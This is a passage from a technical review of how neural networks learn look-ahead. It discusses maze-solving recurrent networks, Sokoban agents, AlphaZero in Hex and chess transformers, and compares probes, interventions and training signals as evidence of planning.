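Some of the many transformers trained in the study solved mazes well even though linear probes could not read a map from them, while the very best did have a readable map. Either a linear map helps but is not necessary, or some good networks store the map in a form that a linear probe misses. Hallway is also smaller than Jirpy and trained on easier mazes, so the absence of forks may not be the reason it lacks a map.

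Knowing exactly when the map forms during training would not establish when planning emerges. To find that out, someone would have to repeat at each checkpoint the interventions that Spies and colleagues made on finished networks. If opening a passage at first changed only the step next to it, and at later checkpoints also changed steps further back, the network would have gradually learned to look ahead.

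### Filling in dead ends

Recurrent maze networks receive a picture of a maze and mark every pixel that belongs to the route. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a set of such mazes, measuring 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 pixels, and counted a maze as solved only if the network got every pixel right. Researchers later tested whether a network trained on small mazes could solve much larger ones by running longer.

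Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined a network of this kind called DT-Net, which Bansal and colleagues had built in 2022. It applies one block of layers over and over:

*u*(new) = T(*u*(old), *d*).

Here *u* is the network's internal state and *d* is the picture, which the block receives at every repetition. The block uses the same weights each time. In training, the network first runs for a random number of repetitions, which don't count towards the weight changes. It then has to produce the solution within a second random number of repetitions. This encourages the block to improve whatever partial solution it receives, so that more repetitions help.

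DT-Net trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels, none with loops. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size tested, up to 99×99. Knutson and colleagues looked for a procedure that could explain this generalisation, and the best match they found is dead-end filling. Its only rule is to fill any open square with a single open neighbour, except the start and the target. In the maze below, S is the start, E is the target, # is a wall and x is a filled square.

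```
At the start      After two rounds   After four rounds

#######           #######            #######
#S    #           #S    #            #S  xx#
### # #           ### #x#            ### #x#
#   # #           #   #x#            #xx #x#
# # ###           #x# ###            #x# ###
# #  E#           #x#  E#            #x#  E#
#######           #######            #######
```

Each round fills the last square of every remaining dead end. After four rounds, only the route is left. A larger maze needs more rounds because its dead ends are longer, but the rule stays the same. Each update depends only on neighbouring squares, as with the kernels that extend a planned path in the Sokoban network.

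The rule fails on loops because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the loop stays in the answer along with the route. DT-Net makes the same mistake. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops, its output matched dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time. The shared mistakes matter most because every correct procedure gives the same answer in a maze with only one route. Knutson and colleagues also mention earlier evidence, from Schwarzschild and colleagues in 2023, that the intermediate steps of the two procedures partly agree.

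Dead-end filling finds a complete route by removing every square that cannot be on it. The remaining squares form the correct route because only one is possible. This is hardly planning in the sense used for Sokoban, since the method never generates a candidate route and works out its consequences. Removing squares this way would not be enough in Sokoban, where the agent must also be able to get behind each box and push the boxes in a workable order.

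### Where extrapolation fails

DT-Net has not learned dead-end filling exactly. In all its training mazes, the start had a single exit. When Knutson and colleagues allowed several exits, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and running it for longer did not help. Dead-end filling would solve these mazes, because the extra exits lead to dead ends that it fills like any others. The network seems to depend in some way on the start having only one exit. Failures become more common as the number of exits grows, but otherwise show no clear pattern.

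A second network, PI-Net, was less sensitive to this change and fell only from 100% to 94%. But it was worse at extrapolating to large mazes and began to fail above 59×59. Its answers usually resemble those of dead-end filling, but with a few pieces of the route missing.

The researchers created loops by opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability. DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly as this probability rose, and running the network for more than 30 repetitions did not improve it. A network that fills dead ends would behave like this, since further repetitions change nothing once the dead ends are filled.

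A maze-solving network's internal state may keep changing after its answer has settled. In 98 of 100 mazes of 59×59 pixels, DT-Net's state ended up alternating between two values, although it solved the mazes correctly. PI-Net's state always settled, but the network made more mistakes on large mazes. Researchers who want to measure how long a recurrent network takes to finish a plan, in Sokoban or in mazes, should follow the decoded plan. If they followed the raw memory, they could conclude that the network was still working long after its answer had stopped changing.

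Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. Opening each wall with a probability of just 1% greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy. They describe the change to the training data as very small, but it affects more mazes than the figure suggests. A loop-free maze of this size has 16 walls that could open, so the share of mazes with at least one loop is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%.

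The new networks did better on loops but generalized less well to larger mazes, and no known procedure that the researchers tried matched what they did. The researchers suggest that the loops may have pushed DT-Net towards a different kind of solution. A network that handles loops must prefer the shorter of two routes, which is closer to planning than dead-end filling is. The comparison shows that the training mazes influence which procedure a network learns. But because it, too, is between separate finished networks, it does not show whether any network starts with dead-end filling and later replaces it.

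Checkpoints of DT-Net could show how dead-end filling itself develops, and the test would need mazes with dead ends of different lengths. Suppose that the network fills each square correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then fills a dead end of *n* squares correctly with probability *q*ⁿ:

| Chance of filling one square correctly | Dead end of 10 squares | Dead end of 100 squares |
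|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small improvement in the rule could therefore look like steady progress on small mazes and a sudden new ability on large ones. Measuring how often each checkpoint fills a single square correctly would show whether the rule itself changed abruptly.

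## Learning from search results compared with learning from reward

AlphaZero and Leela learn to choose moves by imitating the results of a search, while the Sokoban agents learn only from the rewards they earn. Both kinds of network represent future moves, so either training method can lead to look-ahead. But the two training methods encourage look-ahead in different ways, which could affect when it appears.

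### The two losses

For each position in a training game, AlphaZero's search produces a target, the share of its visits that went to each move. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, give a loss equivalent to

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ target(*m*) · ln π(*m*) + *c* · |θ|².

The first term trains the value head to predict the game's result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is a cross-entropy that trains the policy head to match how often the search visited each move, as in Leela. The third discourages large weights θ.

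The Sokoban agents have no such target for their moves. With the settings of Guez and colleagues, and leaving out some minor terms, their loss is

−(*g* − *v*) · ln π(*a*) + 0.5 · (*g* − *v*)² − 0.01 · *H*(π).

The first term trains the policy by comparing the return *g* with the predicted return *v*, and the second trains the value head. *H* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, and including it keeps the agent trying different ones.

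Training uses 20-step stretches, so *g* contains at most 20 steps of real rewards, followed by the value head's prediction of later rewards. If a push leads to a reward 40 steps later, the policy can learn to make that push only after the value head has learned to recognise promising positions along the way.

Both value heads therefore learn from outcomes, and the main difference is in how the policy learns. Even AlphaZero's search targets depend indirectly on game outcomes, because the search uses the value head to evaluate positions.

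### One position under both kinds of training

In the position below, @ is the agent, B is the last box and T is the last target.

```
#####
#   #
#@B #
#   #
# T #
#####
```

Pushing the box right leaves it against a wall, and the agent can never bring it back to the middle column. The quickest solution is up, right, down, down. The step up earns no reward by itself, and its benefit appears only three moves later, when the box reaches the target.

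Suppose the network gives 20% probability to up, 60% to right and 10% each to down and left, and its value head predicts a return of 3. Under the rewards used by Guez and colleagues, playing the quickest solution returns 0.97³ × 11, minus about 0.04 in step penalties, which comes to 10.0. Ruining the level with 100 steps left returns about −0.3.

The policy head turns a score for each move into probabilities. After the agent takes action *a*, reward training changes the score of each move *k* in proportion to

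(*g* − *v*) · (1 − π(*k*)) if *k* is the action taken, and −(*g* − *v*) · π(*k*) otherwise.

For the search route, suppose someone adapts AlphaZero's search to Sokoban. The search uses the game's rules, so it can simulate the four-move solution. Say it gives 80% of its visits to up, 10% to right, 6% to down and 4% to left. Training then changes each score in proportion to target(*k*) − π(*k*).

| Feedback | Up | Right | Down | Left |
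|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search target | +0.60 | −0.50 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Reward, after going up and solving the level | +5.6 | −4.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Reward, after going up but ruining the level later | −2.6 | +2.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Reward, after pushing right | +0.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The first row can be compared with the others by sign but not by size, because the sizes in the other rows depend on the scale of the rewards. The search target favours the correct move regardless of what the agent does next. Reward training strongly favours the correct move if the agent goes on to succeed, but if the agent makes a mistake later, it penalises the correct move and makes the fatal push more likely.

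Such mistakes are common early in training. If the agent has a 25% chance of choosing each of the other three moves correctly, it plays the quickest solution in 0.3% of attempts (0.2 × 0.25³), although it may also succeed by a longer route. Over many attempts, the contradictory updates largely cancel out and the step up becomes more likely, because it sometimes leads to a solution and the push to the right never does.

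The search target can also be wrong. A search mainly explores moves that the network already rates highly, so with few visits and a poor network it might never find the solution. The target would then mostly repeat the network's mistake.

### What each kind of training favours

The loss on search targets depends only on how closely the network's move probabilities match the search's visit counts. Working out a mate and recognising a familiar pattern would therefore have the same loss if they gave the same probabilities. Look-ahead should develop where it predicts the search's choices better than patterns can, given the network's size and depth. Even a correct target does not guarantee this, because in the forgotten puzzles Leela's network overrides solutions that its search almost always favours.

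A network trained only on reward learns to plan only if planning raises its return. If a rule about corners already solves a level, the network gains little from working out the route. Neither training on search results nor training on reward requires the network to search internally, and Taufeeque and colleagues at first doubted that the DRC does.

The two kinds of training may lead a network to learn the parts of a long solution in different orders. Training on search results teaches the first move of a combination separately from the rest. A chess network could therefore learn that a certain sacrifice is usually good before it represents the mate that follows, and during a game the search would find the continuation. A Sokoban agent trained on reward gains nothing from a good first push unless it can also complete the solution. It would probably learn to complete nearly solved positions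 first, and then learn the moves that lead to them. Its plans would therefore tend to grow longer during training, but no study has tested whether the order differs between the two kinds of training.

A result from Guez and colleagues fits this account of reward training. DRC networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. This is surprising, because a small set should be easier to memorise. The researchers suspect that a varied set includes enough easy levels to lead the agent gradually towards harder ones, whereas an agent with few levels can get stuck on those it has never solved.

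Training on search results could produce a similar progression, because the search looks further along good lines as the network improves. Early in training, the network should mostly learn what a shallow search can find, such as how to win a piece. This would fit with AlphaZero learning about material before king safety, although that order could also arise because piece counts are easier to represent.

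The losses also differ in how they account for speed. Discounting and step penalties make a short Sokoban solution worth more than a long one. AlphaZero's loss has neither, so a win in two moves counts the same as a win in twenty. In one won Hex position, Lovering and colleagues found that AlphaZero took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. This training does little to make a network represent the shortest route to a win if every reasonable route wins.

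### Search learns first in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain. Lovering and colleagues studied agents trained for a 9×9 board and asked when the agents' search and policy network each learned to use familiar patterns.

The simplest pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other and connects the pieces. The researchers tested nine concepts. Seven, including the bridge, help a player connect pieces or attack or defend along an edge. The other two concern cells where a move is useless.

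The main agent's network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search examines 64 positions per move. It won 92.2% of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong conventional program. At each of about 20 checkpoints, the researchers trained probes on roughly 2,000 examples and tested them on about 500. They also gave the agent 100 positions per concept and repeated this with three random seeds. For the seven helpful concepts, they chose positions in which using the concept was the only way to win, because an agent that doesn't favor faster wins might otherwise win later without it.

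*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* applied this second test to the move the search preferred and to the move the policy network preferred alone. It reports that the search passed earlier in training than the policy network did. AlphaZero's search therefore used the concepts first, and the network later learned to choose the same moves.

The training method makes this order likely. Suppose the policy gives the correct reply a probability of 10% and a losing reply 20%. The policy fails the test, but the search may try both moves, find that the correct one leads to a win and choose it. The policy passes only after enough training on such results. The opposite order was still possible, because a poor value head could make the search reject a correct move. The study had about 20 checkpoints, so it could not measure a lag much shorter than 5% of training.

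The network's later success does not show that it had learned to look ahead. To complete a bridge, it only needs to take one of the two cells when the opponent takes the other. The search may have found this reply by examining the moves that follow, and the network could then have learned the rule without learning to look ahead. Lovering and colleagues made no interventions that could distinguish lookahead from this simple rule.

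The agent also never fully learned to avoid useless moves, and still played them in 25% of the relevant tests at the end of training. The loss may again be the cause, because it does not penalise a wasted move in a position that is already won.

### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Another way to learn from search is to train a network on a chess engine's evaluations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the bin for a given position and move.

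Their largest transformer has 270 million weights. To play, it scores every legal move separately and chooses the best. During training, it never plays games, and its teacher does not improve.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
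| Leela, policy head only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

On puzzles, the transformer nearly matches AlphaZero with search, but in the tournament it is about 170 points weaker than AlphaZero and 400 points weaker than its teacher. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

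The network's rating against people also depended on some help from Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favor a mate in three over a mate in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, much as AlphaZero wasted moves in Hex. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed that the position was winning. The network reached these winning positions without help.

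Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the transformer has learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation method, but their evidence shows only that it approximates the results. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so it can't be solving most of them by recalling whole positions, but it could still be combining many patterns. The tests that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela could help show whether the transformer represents future moves.

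*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the puzzle score can depend on details of training. An ordinary classification loss penalises a guess in a neighbouring bin as much as one at the other end of the scale. The paper instead spreads each correct answer over several neighbouring bins, so near misses are penalised less. With the same Stockfish data, this change closed the remaining gap to AlphaZero with search on puzzles, and Ruoss and colleagues adopted it. Matching the puzzle score of an engine that uses search is therefore weak evidence that a network searches internally.

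### Comparisons with Leela

The Leela Chess Zero team also found its own networks ahead when it tested them on 1,000 difficult puzzles, rated between 2200 and 2800, in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). The latest Leela value heads solved considerably more puzzles than DeepMind reported for its 270-million-weight transformer. Even the policy head of BT4, one of Leela's transformers, did better than DeepMind's network, even though DeepMind's had the advantage of scoring every legal move.

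Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's newer networks outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation, and they attribute this to Leela's adaptations to chess. Leela's developers design their networks for chess and aim for the strongest possible play. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela team point out that Ruoss and colleagues aimed instead to distil a search-based engine into a transformer. The comparison therefore does not show that learning from self-play searches is better than learning from Stockfish.

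The Leela team also compared two networks with the same architecture, T2 and T80. T80's policy head solves considerably more of the hardest puzzles, which the team attributes to reinforcement learning. But the post does not describe T2's training, and Leela's reinforcement learning itself uses search targets, so the result does not compare learning from search targets with learning from reward alone.

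The best controlled comparison of training targets comes from Ruoss and colleagues. They trained a small transformer, with 9 million weights, on three kinds of information from Stockfish:

- the value of each legal move, which led to 83.3% of puzzles solved;
- the value of each position, which led to 77.5%;
- only the best move, which led to 65.7%.

Much of the advantage of training on move values came from having about 30 times as much data. When all three networks received the same number of examples, those trained on move values and position values played about equally well, but the one trained on best moves remained about 250 Elo points behind. This may be partly because a best move doesn't show how good the alternatives are. The network trained on position values also had help during play, because a program tried each legal move and used the network to evaluate the resulting position.

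The form of the training signal can therefore considerably change the strength of networks with the same architecture. But all three signals came from a search, and the comparison measured strength rather than look-ahead.

### Separating the signal from the game and the network

Comparing the chess and Sokoban studies can't show how reward and search targets affect planning, because too much else differs. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is about 85 times as large as the DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues, keeps no memory between moves and plays against an opponent. If plans appeared earlier in one network than in the other, any of these differences could be responsible. Including MuZero and Thinker would add another difference, because they plan with a model of the game.

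Guez and colleagues came close to running the necessary experiment. Besides training DRC networks on reward, they trained the same architectures to imitate an expert Sokoban player. The larger DRC(3,3) again generalised better than the smaller DRC(1,1). But they reported only how accurately the imitators predicted the expert's actions, not whether thinking steps helped them, and the probes for decoding their plans were developed years later.

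A fuller version would train DRC(3,3) networks on the same Sokoban levels in three ways: from reward alone, from the visit counts of a search that improves with the network, and from the moves of a fixed expert. Each training method would need several random seeds and frequent checkpoints.

The networks should also see similar positions. AlphaZero normally uses its search to choose training moves, so a search-trained Sokoban agent would spend more time in promising positions than a beginner that learns from reward. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of the training target by letting every network choose its own moves and using the search or the expert only to label the positions it reaches. Leela's history suggests that a network need not play the games it learns from. According to *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Leela's J networks learned from games that other Leela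 networks had played against themselves, and became stronger than those networks.

The time needed for searching seems manageable. Guez and colleagues report that a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours. If that time covers all 3,332 levels, the search took about 11 seconds per level, and most training levels are much easier. Labelling every position would take longer than solving each level once, but researchers could start with a subset.

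They should then compare checkpoints that solve the same share of levels, since one kind of training may be faster. At each checkpoint, they could write a different route into the agent's memory and measure how often the agent follows it. If the reward-trained agents followed the new route much more often, reward would favour plans that guide behaviour, while agents trained by imitation would rely more on patterns. If all three followed it equally often, plans would more likely develop because of the DRC's design and the demands of Sokoban.

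## How size, depth and recurrence affect learned look-ahead

A network can plan only as far as its design lets information travel before it acts. In the Sokoban agents, the size of the convolutional filters sets this limit. A 3×3 filter combines each square with its eight neighbours, so each layer moves information one square.

### How far a plan can spread before a move

The nine layers that DRC(3,3) applies before each move can carry information nine squares, and the encoder adds a few more. The playing area is eight squares wide, so this is enough to connect any two squares in a straight line. In the small corridor level, for example, box B is four squares from box A, so information about B can reach A's square after four layers.

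A planned route takes longer because it has to go around walls. The plan extension kernels add a square to a route only when a neighbouring square already belongs to it. After *t* environment steps, a route that grows from one end can therefore cover at most

*D* × *N* × *t*

squares, or twice as many if it grows from both ends. For DRC(3,3), the limit is nine squares from each end before the first move.

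Bush and colleagues built corridor levels that show how close their agent comes to this limit. The table is based on the assumption that the route grows backward from the far box, as it did in the longest corridors they examined.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps required by the nine-square limit | Thinking steps the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 0 |
| 6 squares | 0 | 1 |
| 10 squares | 1 | 2 |
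| 14 squares | 1 | 3 |

The agent plans at about half the speed its design allows. This may be because many of the extension kernels described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* connect a layer to its own output from the previous tick, so they act three times per action instead of nine.

Memory relaxes the limit because the network can continue an unfinished route at the next step. By its sixth move, DRC(3,3) has applied 54 layers in sequence. Success depends on how many of them it applies before the first push that it cannot undo, so pacing in front of a box can help.

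Two parts of the DRC avoid the one-square limit. The pooled summary gives every square information about the whole board at the next tick, but doesn't preserve where each thing is. The fully connected layer at the end takes input from all the squares at once, so a distant box can influence the next move even if no filter has connected it to the agent. Neither part can easily trace a winding route, because each combines the whole board in a single operation.

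Attention removes the limit on distance, but Leela's network still has only 15 layers in which to choose a move. If it worked out a line one move at a time, the number of layers would limit the line's length. Cruz found only weak traces of the seventh move, which would fit a network that used about two layers per move. However, the network may process several moves in parallel, and the traces could be weak for other reasons.

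### Comparing networks on the same levels

Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several kinds of network on the unfiltered Sokoban levels. The table shows how many test levels each network solved.

| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
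| Plain convolutional network | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model of the game | 21% | 84% |
| Plain LSTM | Memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that imitate value iteration, a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning structure (I2A, ATreeC and VIN) all perform worse than the plain convolutional network. The results show that a network can learn to play Sokoban well without a design that copies a planning algorithm. They don't show that such a design is useless, because VIN had only about 62,500 weights, and I2A solved 90% of levels in its original study, where it started with an already trained model of the game.

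The DRC's lead over the ResNet does not come from having more weights, since the ResNet in Taufeeque and colleagues' replication has more than twice as many as DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues listed 52.6 million weights for their ResNet, but they confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that some of the counts in their paper were typographical errors.

High solve rates on unfiltered levels are also weak evidence of planning. The small network that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels was a DRC(1,1), which runs one layer once per move. Without its memory it could not carry a route from one move to the next, yet it still solved about 95% of the easy levels. Most of these levels evidently do not require tracing a long route, so the differences between the better networks depend on the few harder ones.

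Guez and colleagues also compared three ways of arranging nine layers of computation. DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times, DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once, and DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. All three can move information nine squares per action, so any difference in performance must have another cause.

DRC(1,9) did worse than the other two. It has only as many weights as DRC(1,1), and one set of filters may not be enough to start routes, extend them and choose between them. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but about matched it in the end. When Guez and colleagues trained both on medium levels for a billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. Repeating the same layers therefore seems to help early in training, and having more distinct layers seems to help later.

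Larger DRCs also need fewer training levels to generalise. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels, while DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 points fewer. Guez and colleagues also tested networks trained on four-box levels on seven-box levels. The solve rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). An earlier study reported a 34% drop for I2A.

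A network that memorised levels should do worse on new ones as its capacity grows, so these results suggest learning of a general procedure rather than memorisation. DRC(3,3) has about 30% more weights than DRC(1,1) and also applies nine layers per action instead of one, so the results do not show whether the extra weights or the extra computation made the difference.

### Future moves in a network without memory

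Solve rates cannot show which of these networks plan. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in several agents besides their main one: DRC agents without repeated ticks, DRC agents with additional ticks, a ResNet that plays Sokoban and a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. They don't specify in the main text whether the evidence for each of these other agents came from probes, examples of plans forming or interventions.

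The Mini PacMan result matters because the game, unlike Sokoban, involves chance. In the version used by Guez and colleagues, each ghost moves with 95% probability at every step, so the agent cannot be sure that a route will stay safe. Bush and colleagues still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues give more detail about two of the simpler designs. The table compares them with DRC(3,3) by the F1 score of a probe that predicts the direction of future box moves.

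| Network | Probe's F1 score | How the plan forms | Effect of editing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 86.4% | Improves over ticks and thinking steps | Box follows the edit in 49.3% of cases |
| DRC(1,1) | 72.3% | Improves over thinking steps | No figure given |
| ResNet | 84.5% | Improves through the layers of a single pass | No figure given |

The 49.3% is an average over edits on hard levels, and many of those edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

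DRC(1,1) predicts nearby box moves well but is worse than DRC(3,3) at predicting distant ones. Extra thinking time makes it less greedy too, and it shows a similar planning effect during training. Unlike DRC(3,3), it does not solve levels with longer solutions when given more thinking steps. A single layer therefore seems to be enough for short plans, but more time does not fully make up for its limited capacity.

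The ResNet result is more surprising because this network has no memory. Its probe predicts box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The network has 27 convolutional layers, three times as many as DRC(3,3) applies per action, and their 4×4 filters each move information by at least one square. This is deep enough to trace a fairly long route in one pass, but the network must recompute the route after every move. As expected, the decoded plan does not improve as the level goes on.

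If the ResNet uses this plan, enough layers in a single pass can replace recurrence for planning in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's plan as causal, but they report no intervention results. The probe is also less convincing than the one for DRC(3,3). It combines 1,024 activations from all the layers, compared with 192 for the DRC, and the best probe on a single layer reaches only 63.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. Alternatively, the larger probe may be constructing a prediction that no part of the network uses.

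Running the same probe on an untrained ResNet would show how much of the probe's score depends on training. Editing the decoded route would test the claim about recurrence more directly. Researchers would have to repeat the edit at every move, because the ResNet carries no activations over from one move to the next.

### Stronger kernels for larger boards

The DRC's filters work on a board of any size, so researchers can test whether its planning procedure also works on boards larger than those it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer with probes and tested the agent on 1,173 human-made levels. It solved 45% of those no larger than the training boards, 19% of those larger in one dimension and 13% of those larger in both. Size may not explain the whole decline, since the larger levels may also be harder in other ways. The replacement output layer is also imperfect,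 choosing the original network's move only 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

The zigzag levels are a cleaner test because they are simple apart from their length. The agent has to move boxes through a series of vertical lanes to reach the targets. It could not solve levels larger than 15×15 no matter how many thinking steps it received, so the limit on how fast information spreads cannot explain the failure.

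Stronger recurrent weights make a planned path fade less with distance, so multiplying them by 1.2 extended the agent's range to 25×25 levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also reports that scaling the extension kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, which has 16 times the area of a training board. This result is less certain, because a plan got stuck in a loop on a 40×40 level at the same factor.

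The simple model of fading used earlier shows why the factor has to be chosen carefully. Suppose that a path keeps 80% of its activation with each square, which gives it a reach of about 10 squares. The two factors would change this as follows:

| Factor | Activation kept per square | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 10 squares |
| 1.2 | 96% | 56 squares |
| 1.4 | 112% | No limit |

Above 100%, the activation grows as it spreads, so a false path would no longer die out. The real network's gates and tanh functions prevent unlimited growth, but the same problem could explain the loop and the chaotic activations elsewhere on the board.

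The agent's procedure for extending routes is therefore general, but the strength of its weights suits the boards it trained on. Stronger kernels would have added little reward on 10×10 boards and might have kept bad routes active for too long. If this explanation is right, a DRC trained on larger boards should develop stronger kernels.

### Deeper layers at higher skill settings in chess

There is less evidence on how size affects look-ahead in chess. Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer solved about 12 percentage points more puzzles than their version with 9 million weights. The two results come from different experiments, so size may not be the only cause, and the higher score could reflect better pattern recognition rather than look-ahead. Comparing the two Leela networks in Jenner and colleagues' study doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because Jenner and colleagues chose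 puzzles that the small network failed and the large one solved.

Depth is easier to study within a single network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Its input includes an Elo rating, so the same weights can produce weak or strong play. The version Litman studied has 23 million weights and eight layers, each with 16 attention heads.

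Litman removed each head in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If *m*(*l*) is the total change from removing the heads in layer *l* one at a time, the average depth of the computation is

centre = Σ *l* · *m*(*l*) / Σ *m*(*l*).

For example, if the heads in layer 2 contribute 3 units and those in layer 6 contribute 1, the centre is (6 + 6) / 4 = 3. If layer 6's contribution rises to 3, the centre moves to (6 + 18) / 6 = 4, even though layer 2's contribution is unchanged.

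Most of the study concerns forks, in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. It moved deeper at each of the 18 increases in rating. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at all ratings, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. Stronger play therefore adds specialised computation while still using the simpler computation found in weaker play.

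Confidence alone does not explain the shift. At higher ratings, the network's most probable blunders became less likely, but the centre for those moves still moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper.

Litman compares the result to human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The puzzle results do not support a close parallel. If deeper layers were extending the network's look-ahead, the shift should be larger for longer combinations. After subtracting the shift for the best other move in the same position, Litman found the following:

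| Type of puzzle | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |

The differences between the three kinds of mate are within the margin of error. The shift is by far the largest for forks, which are visible as soon as the knight lands. The deeper heads may therefore recognise complicated attacks without looking further ahead.

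The main results also come from one size of network, although Litman says that early tests on versions with 5 million and 79 million weights suggest the same pattern. The study covers attention heads but not the network's other components. Maia-3 uses the same finished weights for both weak and strong play, so a low rating setting is not equivalent to an early checkpoint, and the shift does not show that the network learned its shallow computations first.

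### What a design allows and what training finds

A network's design may allow planning that the network never learns in training. In the zigzag levels, for example, a small change to the weights gave the agent an ability it had not learned. Comparing solve rates after the same amount of training therefore doesn't show whether a network does badly because it cannot represent a good plan or because it is slow to learn one.

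The replication by Taufeeque and colleagues makes it possible to compare the DRC and the ResNet at equal skill on easy levels.

| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC(3,3) | 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |

The ResNet needed ten times as much training as the DRC to reach 95.4% on the unfiltered test, but it then did about as well on medium levels. To reach 97.9%, it needed four times as much training, and it then scored seven points lower than the DRC on medium levels. Some of this gap could be chance, because the unfiltered test had only 1,000 levels and a small error in matching the networks on it corresponds to several points on the medium set. Much of the DRC's advantage therefore seems to be that it learns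 faster, though it may also have a higher limit.

Weight sharing could explain why the DRC learns faster. When training improves a DRC kernel that extends routes, the improvement applies at all three ticks and every later step. In the ResNet, each layer has to learn to extend routes separately.

In other experiments by Guez and colleagues, too, the network that learned faster at first did not perform better in the end. Without the pooled summary of the board, DRC(3,3) learned much more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. In a simple navigation game on a 32×32 grid, VIN's built-in planning structure gave it an early lead. After a million steps, it solved 80% of levels, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3). After ten million steps, DRC(3,3) was slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%.

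To find out what limits the ResNet, researchers could train it to copy a trained DRC's moves and decoded plans instead of learning from reward. If it then matched the DRC on medium and hard levels, its design would be adequate and the limit would come from reward training. If it still fell short with plenty of examples, the more likely cause would be its lack of memory or the number of layers it can apply before each move.

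## What probes and interventions can each say about when planning began

A probe can predict future box moves from the ResNet's activations, but the ResNet may not use that information to choose its moves. A probe can sometimes predict future moves even from a network that has no plan, so relying on probes alone may give the wrong date for when planning began.

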